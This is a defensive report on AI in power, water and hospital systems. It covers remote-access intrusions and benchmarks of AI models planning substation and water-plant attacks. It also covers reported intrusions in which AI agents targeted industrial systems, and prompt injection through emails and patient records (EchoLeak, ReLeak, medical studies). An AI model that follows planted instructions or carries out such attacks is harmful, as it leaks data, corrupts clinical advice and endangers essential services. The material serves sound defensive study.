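# Securing AI systems in critical infrastructure against remote compromise

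## AI in power, water and health services, and the ways it is reached remotely

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water and hospital care. The organisations that run these services have used computers to monitor and control physical equipment for decades. They are now adding AI models to forecast demand, rank repairs and write up medical consultations. Some of these models run in a technology company's data centre, and the operator reaches them over a network. Others run on a machine in the operator's own building. Remote compromise happens when an attacker gains control of such a system, or of what it produces, without entering the site. How much it helps to keep the model in the building depends on what the model connects to, and so on the layout of the utility or hospital around it.

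### The parts of a utility and a hospital

Information technology (IT) is an organisation's office and business computing, such as email, billing, and customer or patient records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as substations, pumps and building systems. The control network connects OT devices to the people and software that run them.

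In a water pumping station, a sensor measures the level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the sensor continually and starts the pump when the level drops too low. At a remote substation, a similar device called a remote terminal unit (RTU) does similar work and reports back over a long-distance link. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from these controllers and sends commands back to them. Control room staff operate it through screens called the human-machine interface (HMI). The readings also go into the historian, a database that stores process data for years. Predictive models learn from this data and office planners want it too, so copies tend to leave the control network.

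Engineers commonly sort all this equipment using the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0, where sensors and motors connect to the physical process, to 5, the corporate network. The most important boundary for security is between levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT. Some operators install a one-way transfer link there, which lets data leave the control network and physically or logically prevents anything from coming back.

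A hospital fits this scheme loosely. It has ordinary OT, such as theatre ventilation, medical gas supply and backup generators. It also has infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners, which act on patients or measure them and exchange data with clinical software. But much of its care depends on IT. A power distributor can keep supplying electricity for a week without its billing system, whereas a hospital that loses its patient records is in difficulty the same day. A hospital system at a high Purdue level can therefore still be essential to care.

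### Which AI sits at which level

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training rather than rules that someone wrote. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. A model server loads the model and answers requests to it. Predictive models take in readings and produce a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the chance that a transformer will fail. Large language models take in text and produce text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text, such as querying a database, sending a message or changing a setting.

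In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators. The document begins by placing AI uses on the Purdue levels, and the table condenses its version.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Established and potential AI uses |
|---|---|---|
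| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Readings that feed the training of predictive models or reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models on some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, HMIs | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
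| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management | Maintenance forecasts from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and business IT | Language models and agents for business work; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. This division is customary, and nothing in the technology enforces it. One reason for it is that developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA points out, so the same question can get two different answers. That makes language models poorly suited to systems that open breakers.

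The uses in the table also differ in whether a person decides how to act on the model's output. In an advisory use, a person receives a forecast, an alert or a draft and decides what to do with it. In a control use, the output changes the state of equipment without human review. Only the level 1 entry is clearly a control use, and its models are small and perform narrow tasks. Most automatic control in OT doesn't use a learned model, since PLC logic and many safety shutdown systems follow fixed rules.

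### Adoption in 2026

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, that AI is fast becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to safeguard it. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to a stream of cyber threats that they still struggle with. The available surveys bear out the speed of adoption but give less support to the idea that AI already runs the core equipment.

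The broadest recent figures for electricity come from an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities, described in *Deloitte*, an article in the trade publication T&D World. All 60 utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% were doing so with generative AI (models that produce text or images) and 38% with agents. The most mature uses were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. These figures count a trial in one department the same as a system that a whole company relies on, and they leave out municipal and cooperative utilities. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* gives lower figures for specific uses, with 62% of utilities using AI to forecast demand and 53% using it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring.

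Almost all of these uses are advisory. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, describes machine learning as decision support that gives its operators insights and recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Some 70 executives and engineers at a transatlantic roundtable agreed that the near-term opportunity lies in helping engineers and operators work faster, not in replacing them (Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*). The analyst firm Verdantix finds that adoption remains limited in real-time autonomous control (*Market Insight*). Two years earlier, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in OT among the uses its sources reported. Deloitte's 38% for agents may mean that this has begun to change, but the figure does not separate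 agents that handle paperwork from agents on or near a control network.

Regulators lack this information too. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 covering gas, water and electric utilities. Utilities must now report their AI uses twice a year and state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative, with the first filings due in 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Some companies may find this hard. An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) doubts that the typical utility could trace afterwards which data an AI system used, what it did and why.

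The water sector lags well behind in adopting AI. A survey of 100 water and wastewater professionals in WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found almost no AI adoption in asset management. The sample was small, and the finding covers only one kind of work. Interest in AI exceeds its use. In an American Water Works Association (AWWA) survey, 56% expected some benefit from generative AI, while 49% had no policy to govern AI use.

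Hospitals have gone furthest in adopting AI, and the evidence on them is the best. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers collected from 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025. It found that 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year before. The most common use was ambient documentation (73%), in which software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, followed by predicting the course or risks of an inpatient's illness (70%). Just over half used AI for clinical decision support, and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Small rural hospitals with "critical access" status were less likely than others to have predictive AI but no less likely to have generative AI, so the newer tools are also reaching hospitals that seldom have a large security team.

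The federal health IT office, ASTP (2025), put the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their electronic health record at 71% for 2024, while Richwine and colleagues put it at 57% for 2025. The drop more likely reflects a change in the questions than hospitals switching models off on that scale. The general trend toward wider use is not in doubt, since doctors report it too. In AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported another survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions.

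Outside developers supply most of these hospital tools. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used models from third-party developers and 61% used models from the company that supplies their health record system. 29% reported tools they had developed themselves, but Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a commercial model with the hospital's own instructions. Their survey covered who made the tools but not where they run.

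### Hosting and remote access

An operator can host a model in four ways.

- **Cloud hosting:** the model runs in a provider's data centre and the operator reaches it over a network.
- **Managed on-premises hosting:** the model runs in the operator's building on equipment that an outside company installs and manages.
- **Self-run hosting:** the operator runs the model and its software itself, on hardware it controls, often with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run.
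- **Disconnected hosting:** the operator or a supplier provides a system with no network link to the outside, and updates arrive by a checked manual transfer.

Remote model access is any connection that crosses the operator's boundary, in either direction, to use, manage or update a model. It comes in three kinds, and one system can have all of them.

The most familiar form of remote access is an operator calling a model hosted elsewhere. When an engineer types a question, the operator's software adds relevant data, such as the last hour of readings from a power line, and a credential that identifies the customer. It encrypts the request and sends it to the provider's model server, and the answer comes back over the same connection. The operator's firewall never has to accept an incoming connection, but operating data leaves the operator's network and the provider's output enters it. If the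 model is part of an agent, that output may be an instruction to a tool.

People outside the network can also connect to a model inside it. An on-call doctor might log in from home, or a contractor might check a maintenance forecast from another city. Some systems are also open to the public. In the 2025 survey, 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, and if such a chatbot runs on the hospital's own server, anyone who can open the web page can send text to a machine inside the network boundary. This kind of access requires a service at the edge of the network that listens for connections.

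The third kind is the management channel, the connection through which a supplier configures, monitors or updates a system. It need not carry users' questions and answers, so the staff who work with the assistant may not know it exists. The supplier's account often has more power than any user's, enough to replace the model server's software or change what the system logs. In some products the equipment opens the connection from inside the building, so a firewall rule against incoming traffic does not block it. Utilities have faced a similar problem before. Crichton and colleagues recall that the network links that let utilities monitor and operate distant sites also gave attackers new routes in.

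This is why "on-premises", which describes only where the hardware is, does not necessarily mean "disconnected". A supplier-managed machine may answer every question locally and still keep a management channel open at all times. A self-run server has no such supplier, but its administrators may let it download software updates and new weights from the internet, or give an agent on it a tool that looks up the weather on an outside website. It also takes requests from the office network, so an attacker who has taken over one laptop through an email attachment may be able to reach the model without using the server's own internet link. To disconnect the system, the operator has to find and remove every one of these paths, and even then someone still carries update files in by hand.

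### Two running cases

Two fictional organisations serve as examples from here on. Neither has settled where its model will run.

The first is a regional electricity distributor, which owns the local lines between the high-voltage grid and about 400,000 customers. Its assistant, a language model on the office network (level 4), reads a copy of the historian, customers' outage reports and the maintenance log. When a fault takes out a line, the assistant suggests which breakers to open and close so that power reaches customers by another route. A control engineer checks the suggestion against the SCADA screens and carries it out. The assistant has no connection to any breaker, but its advice reaches level 2 through the engineer. During a storm with thirty open faults, the engineer has much less time to check each step than on a quiet afternoon, and a wrong switching sequence can overload a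 line or restore power to one that a repair crew is touching. Managers at the distributor have begun to ask whether the assistant could handle routine faults without the engineer, which would turn an advisory use into a control use.

The second is a group of four hospitals with one shared health record system. Its assistant drafts notes from consultations, reads patients' past records, and advises the emergency department on triage, the order in which patients need to be seen. A nurse sets the priority. On-call doctors use the assistant from home, and an outside supplier maintains it. The assistant has no link to ventilation, medical gas or infusion pumps. However, its draft notes enter the record once a clinician, who may be tired, signs them, and the assistant then treats them as fact at the patient's next visit.

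## How remote intrusions have disrupted essential services, and what AI adds for attackers

Remote attackers have cut power to towns, stopped water plants and forced hospitals to postpone surgeries. None of the well-documented attacks depended on the victim having an AI system. Most began with a connection that existed for ordinary work, such as a contractor's login or a modem at a pumping station. Every operator therefore faces this risk, including those that use no AI, and attackers' new access to capable AI models may increase it.

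### Electricity and heat

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and collected staff passwords there. They used those passwords to reach the control networks through the companies' own remote access, which appeared to lack two-factor authentication, according to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They opened breakers at dozens of substations and disabled equipment that staff needed to close them remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover, and US investigators found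 the companies still working under constraints two months later.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power consumption for a little over an hour. How they got in is less certain. They used a new program that could send commands to breakers without anyone working the operator screens. Engineers again restored power by hand. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would damage the grid, but had failed because of a mistake in their code.

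The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 reached far more sites, but no customer lost heat or electricity. The main first-hand account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the distribution companies that supervise them, during a spell of snow and low temperatures. Each farm had an internet-facing virtual private network (VPN) gateway, which lets staff and contractors reach an internal network remotely. All of these gateways accepted a password without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). Many devices behind the gateways still had their default passwords.

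The attackers damaged the controllers that linked the farms' substations to the distribution companies, and many of these devices would no longer start. The turbines and panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attackers also tried to get into operator screens whose administrator password had been changed from the installer's default, but they failed and left those screens undamaged.

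On the same day, attackers tried to wipe the computers of a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They too had got in through VPN accounts without two-factor authentication. Intruders were active in the plant's network as early as March and had stolen administrator credentials by July, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group returned in December. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the wiping program. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to Static Tundra, a group with links to Russia's FSB security service.

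A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did stop for a while. Investigators took more than three months to work out why, and published the answer in August 2026 in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had started at one of the wind farms. From there they entered a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. This network was separate from the public internet, but its settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. One was a heating plant controller that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control network.

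At about seven in the morning, a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. Half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The quick recovery kept the stoppage short, and customers noticed nothing, but it also deleted the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant at first blamed them and reported the stoppage for information only. Other unexplained faults may also be unrecognised attacks, so the public record probably understates how often such attacks happen.

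CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way, but it found the same open arrangement to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises operators to trust such a network no more than the internet if they have no say in how it is set up. The network was private only in the sense that its membership was meant to be restricted, which gave no protection once an attacker controlled one of the members. The same caution applies to an AI product with "private" in its name.

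### Water

The attackers who hit US water systems in July 2026 needed much less patience. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they disrupted OT at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. By the end of the month, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's public notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CBS News later raised the count to at least 12 states in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The attackers got in through controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. They changed the controllers' settings and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor them or, in some cases, operate the equipment behind them.

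The effects varied from town to town. Braham's treatment plant went offline for nearly two hours, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, which dates the outage to 13 July, two weeks earlier than other reports. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, which staff ran by hand. The City of Maple Plain (2026) told residents on the day of the attack that it had affected automated controls, but that public works staff had switched to contingency procedures and kept water and wastewater services running normally. The city still declared a brief state of emergency. Clayton County in Georgia issued a short boil-water advisory, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

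Some utilities told the FBI they had flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. According to the FBI and EPA, the severity at each site depended on several factors, including whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. In one town, water already in the tower kept the taps running while staff dealt with the attack, ASIS International reports. In a 30 July alert quoted by MeriTalk, CISA noted that some utilities had to rely on manual operation for a sustained period, which is hard for a small town with only a few water staff.

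Minnesota officials had not identified the attackers as of the end of July (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Attribution matters less to defenders than the number of exposed systems. CISA found that attackers had targeted over 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, many of them connected through mobile modems with no firewall (Security Affairs, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). CISA also warned that suppliers and contractors had installed some of these modems without anyone recording them, so even a well-run utility might not know it had one.

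### Hospitals

Hospitals have suffered longer interruptions, and two of the worst came through suppliers. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they launched ransomware, software that makes files unreadable until the victim pays. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading, which halted claims across much of the country. Pharmacy claims recovered in about two weeks, medical claims took longer, and some services were out for months.

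The attackers could disrupt hospitals without breaking into the hospitals' own systems. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in insurers' approval of treatment. Hospitals coped by sending claims through competing companies and borrowing money, partly from UnitedHealth itself.

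On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. How they got in is less well documented than in the Change Healthcare attack. Without the laboratory's systems, hospitals could not get blood results nearly as fast as usual or match blood for transfusions quickly. Staff switched to paper and sent urgent samples to other laboratories, and the NHS appealed for donors of type O blood, which most patients can receive. Over the following months, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

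### Common weaknesses and different recovery times

When investigators have established how attackers got in, they have mostly found old, simple weaknesses. The attackers could reach a remote access system over the internet and log in with only a password, sometimes one unchanged since installation. The heating plant in Poland is a partial exception because its controller was not connected to the internet, but the attack began at a wind farm that was.

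Suppliers widened the damage in two ways. First, contractors who set up many sites tend to set them up alike. CERT Polska describes the reuse of accounts and passwords across energy sites as common practice, and the FBI and EPA warn that similar third-party network arrangements at several water utilities may let attackers repeat a successful attack elsewhere. Second, customers of Change Healthcare and Synnovis lost the supplier's service even though their own systems were intact. Both are examples of common-mode failure, in which one fault or compromise disables many systems at once because they share a component or supplier.

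Recovery took hours in the power and water cases and weeks or months in the health cases. One likely reason is that breakers and pumps still worked, so people who knew the equipment could operate them by hand. A laboratory's analysers may also work after an attack, but a few extra staff with paper forms can't replace the software that matches thousands of orders and results a day to the right patients. The fictional distributor can therefore fall back on crews who can still switch by hand, while the hospital group has to arrange a second laboratory in advance or have staff practise a downtime procedure.

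Ignorance of the machinery has also held attackers back. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing and ransomware. In the few that reached physical equipment, whether the attacker caused damage depended on whether they understood the equipment. One intruder who understood it destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. But in Poland, CERT Polska found that the attackers failed to connect to some of the smaller plant's motor drives, most likely because they had not studied the drives well enough.

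John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication CBINEWS, that industrial systems used to be safer because few people understood them, and that attackers can now have an AI agent learn the systems for them. If attackers lack knowledge of the equipment, he argues, a model that can supply it is more useful to them than another way to break in.

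### How well AI models plan and carry out industrial attacks

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested how far AI models can supply that knowledge. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the study, which was published in October. Researchers gave ten models information about possible industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

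Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest open-weight model from outside the US succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap comes from differences in skill, refusals to help with such a request, or something in the test.

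These results measure only planning. The models did not have to find their target, evade anyone watching the network, or deal with equipment that behaved unexpectedly. Such equipment problems can hinder experienced attackers too, as the failed connections in Poland showed. Frenos also sells security products to the operators its figures are likely to alarm. However, its researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have improved the scores. An attacker with a mediocre plan might also stop a pump by accident. Sabin adds that a failed attack can still do harm, because unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial equipment.

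Academic work comes closer to testing whether models can carry out an attack. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in a digital substation, where the devices that protect and control the grid communicate over a network in standard formats. Thirty tasks required the model to interpret configuration files, and another 30 required it to analyse recorded network traffic. In the other 21, which were live, the model had to find its way around a simulated substation device and often change its state, for example by opening a breaker. The researchers checked the device itself rather than relying on the model's report.

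All the models were good at reading files, and the largest did best overall. The live tasks were much harder when the models had only general-purpose tools. The researchers then gave them tools made for substation equipment, with these results on the live tasks.

| Model | General tools only | With substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
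| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 31.2% | 82.6% |

With the tools, the two open-weight models each gained more than 50 percentage points and beat GPT-5.1's best result without them. This is a concern for defenders because one skilled person can build tools that many less skilled people then use. Keppler and colleagues also report low accuracy on the most damaging tasks, such as disabling a protective device. GPT-5.1 scored almost perfectly with the tools, so most of these failures must have come from the other models or from runs without the tools.

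A simulated device in a laboratory has no control room staff to notice a problem and no neighbouring equipment to trip. However, developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.1, and better results are likely now. Attackers can also improve an existing model's performance by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a company network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used while working brought a roughly equal gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau.

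### AI in real intrusions during 2026

The best official evidence that attackers use AI against industrial equipment is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The five US agencies report that attackers have used AI to write attack scripts for a common family of controllers and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The sectors the attackers target most include energy, water and manufacturing. The agencies say that using AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such an attack takes. They judge that the attackers are probably still exploring targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption, and the advisory describes no outage caused by the scripts.

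This advisory concerns Siemens controllers, while the FBI and EPA had observed the water attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. Some reporting has conflated the two. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, writes that the AI-generated script targeted a device that played a key role in the water attacks. CBINEWS reported in mid-August that there was no evidence of AI in those attacks, and they did not require it, since many of the controllers were on the open internet with weak or default passwords.

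Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at around the same time. The shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply, and neither the type of plant nor the devices involved were publicly known in August. For now, the case counts as a disruption but not as evidence about what AI adds for attackers.

Switzerland has confirmed AI-driven break-ins at infrastructure operators, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The article relays a warning that the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre published on 24 November and further details from its director, Florian Schütz. The agency recorded five incidents within a few days in which attackers used AI agents, and four of them ended in a breach. Three of the targets were critical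 infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two. Schütz said there had been no serious disruption, and there was no indication that the attackers had reached industrial control systems. The agency has not named the victims, so the account is evidence of access to IT systems but not of a threat to power or water supplies.

The evidence for a larger campaign in early July is weaker. Attackers reportedly used up to eight cooperating AI agents, built on open-source software, to break into government systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, where they stole data and passwords. CBINEWS attributes this to unnamed foreign media and identifies neither the companies nor the investigators. Without a statement from a victim or an incident response team, nobody can check how much the agents did by themselves, or whether the energy companies were grid operators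 or, for example, fuel traders. The account doesn't mention any interruption to energy supplies.

Dragos, which sells industrial security and so has an interest in the subject, directly investigated an earlier intrusion at a Mexican water utility. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* calls it the first documented AI-assisted attack on an operational technology (OT) environment, and says an AI identified, assessed and targeted the utility's industrial control systems on its own. Antipov places the utility in Monterrey, names Claude Code and GPT-4.1 as the models, and describes the move against the industrial systems as an attempt.

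By late 2026, AI had helped attackers get into the IT of infrastructure operators and prepare for attacks on OT, but none of these accounts shows that it interrupted service. The specialists Sabin interviewed in August expected roughly this. They think AI has left the methods of breaking in largely unchanged but reduced the time and expertise needed to use them. If they are right, the immediate effect is that more attackers can try more targets, and obscurity protects small utilities less than it once did.

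### Private hosting and the attacker's own model

An operator's decision about where to run its AI does not affect the models that attackers run. If the distributor moves its switching assistant from a cloud provider to a server in its own building, or even disconnects it completely, a forgotten modem at one of its substations is as exposed as before. An attacker in another country can still use an AI agent to look for it. The move does change who can reach the assistant and perhaps turn it against the distributor, but that is a separate danger.

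Companies that host models can watch for misuse and close an attacker's account, but they cannot do this when the attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. In the Frenos tests, the best open-weight model did better than three of the frontier models. CBINEWS reports that University of Toronto researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a program that spread by itself through a test network, adapting to the weaknesses it found. In the same article, Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, advises operators to worry more about models already in circulation than about frontier models.

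Hosting may still have an indirect effect. The Frenos models started with information about their targets, and an assistant that reads maintenance logs and grid data needs a store of the same kind of information. Keeping that store in the operator's building prevents attackers from stealing it from a cloud provider, but they can still steal it from the office network. The intruders at Poland's larger heating plant spent months on its office network collecting sensitive material about its operations.

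The defences against an attacker's AI are therefore mostly the ones that would have helped in the older cases, but they have to be applied faster. Antipov reports that the Swiss agency now recommends that organisations install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. Offices can aim for that, but control networks often can't, because an update may require stopping equipment that has to keep running. For OT, it is more realistic to follow the FBI and EPA's recommendations to take devices off the open internet, use unique passwords and regularly practise manual operation. The distributor would probably gain more from spending a week finding every modem its contractors have installed than from moving its assistant. For the hospital group, the equivalent would be a week spent checking that every supplier's remote login, including that of the company that maintains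 the assistant, requires a second proof of identity.

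## How an AI system can be turned against its operator

Installing an AI assistant adds new weaknesses to those an operator already has. Attackers can plant instructions in what the assistant reads, falsify its reference material, tamper with the model before delivery or steal the keys it uses to reach other systems. Once inside the network, they can also ask the assistant for information. Most of these attacks require no connection to the model, so hosting it on the operator's own premises prevents fewer of them than one might expect.

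### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language model receives a single stream of text that combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has added. It has no reliable way to separate text it should follow from text it should only analyse. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the indirect form as one in which the instructions sit in a document, email, ticket or web page that the application later passes to the model.

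Indirect injection is the greater concern for infrastructure because the attacker doesn't need a login. The fictional distributor's assistant reads customers' outage reports, which anyone can send. The hospital group's assistant reads patient records, which usually include letters from outside clinics.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was the first known case in which prompt injection could extract confidential data from an AI product in commercial use. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. Copilot can read an employee's emails and files, so the attacker, who had no access to Copilot, only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions in it. Its answer contained a link to an outside image,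 which the employee's software loaded automatically, passing internal data to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved websites.

Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) warned that the technique might also work on other assistants that retrieve documents.

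On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the security company Cato Networks. Once again, a single email was enough. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). One safeguard that failed was a documented block on outbound traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft has now fixed specific routes for this kind of attack several times, but the underlying weakness remains.

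A model hosted on the operator's premises would have processed the same emails. Hosting it there might not have stopped the leak either, because in EchoLeak the data left through the employee's application, not the model's server. An operator with a private model would also have to stop the chat window from loading outside content or disconnect the entire network on which staff use the model. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model's advice doesn't need to get data out, since the engineer or nurse reads the answer on site.

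### How often planted text succeeds

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) ran the best test of whether private models stay exposed, in *The Model Knows Better*. They used two open-weight models that a hospital could run itself, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added to each patient record one passage arguing for a wrong answer. Some passages gave the model an order, while others imitated a clinical note. The attacks moved Qwen from the correct answer to the attacker's in 28.7% of cases, and Llama in 52.2%.

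Having several copies of a model discuss a case did not reliably improve resistance to attack. Attacks succeeded 26.8% and 21.7% of the time against two such systems built on Qwen, and 60.9% of the time against one built on Llama. Every copy read the same record, so a passage planted in it could mislead most of them at once and leave too few correct copies to outvote the rest.

Sakib and colleagues also tried seven existing defences. The best defence against each attack stopped passages containing instructions. But a note that cited a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, because it contained no instruction for a filter to detect. When the researchers asked the same model to compare the planted text with only the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases where it had previously followed it.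 They built this check into a defence that tests each clinical judgement in the record separately, and the success rate fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%.

The defence did less well on *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark that plants unsafe recommendations in retrieved documents and scores the answers for clinical harm. There it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 26.5–33.3% to 12.4–19.9%. These figures are probably the better guide to how hospital assistants would perform, because they mostly write free text, as the models did in this test. All of the percentages are for cases where the attacker has already got text into the record. The experiment did not measure how often that happens in hospitals.

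*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, half of them with injected text. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%) and 4 of the 108 others. In a further scenario, three leading models of the time recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs. However, the researchers inserted the text into the patient's own message, as malicious code in a web browser might. An attacker would need control of the user's browser, or of something else between the user and the model, to do this, so the results are a poor guide to attacks that use planted documents.

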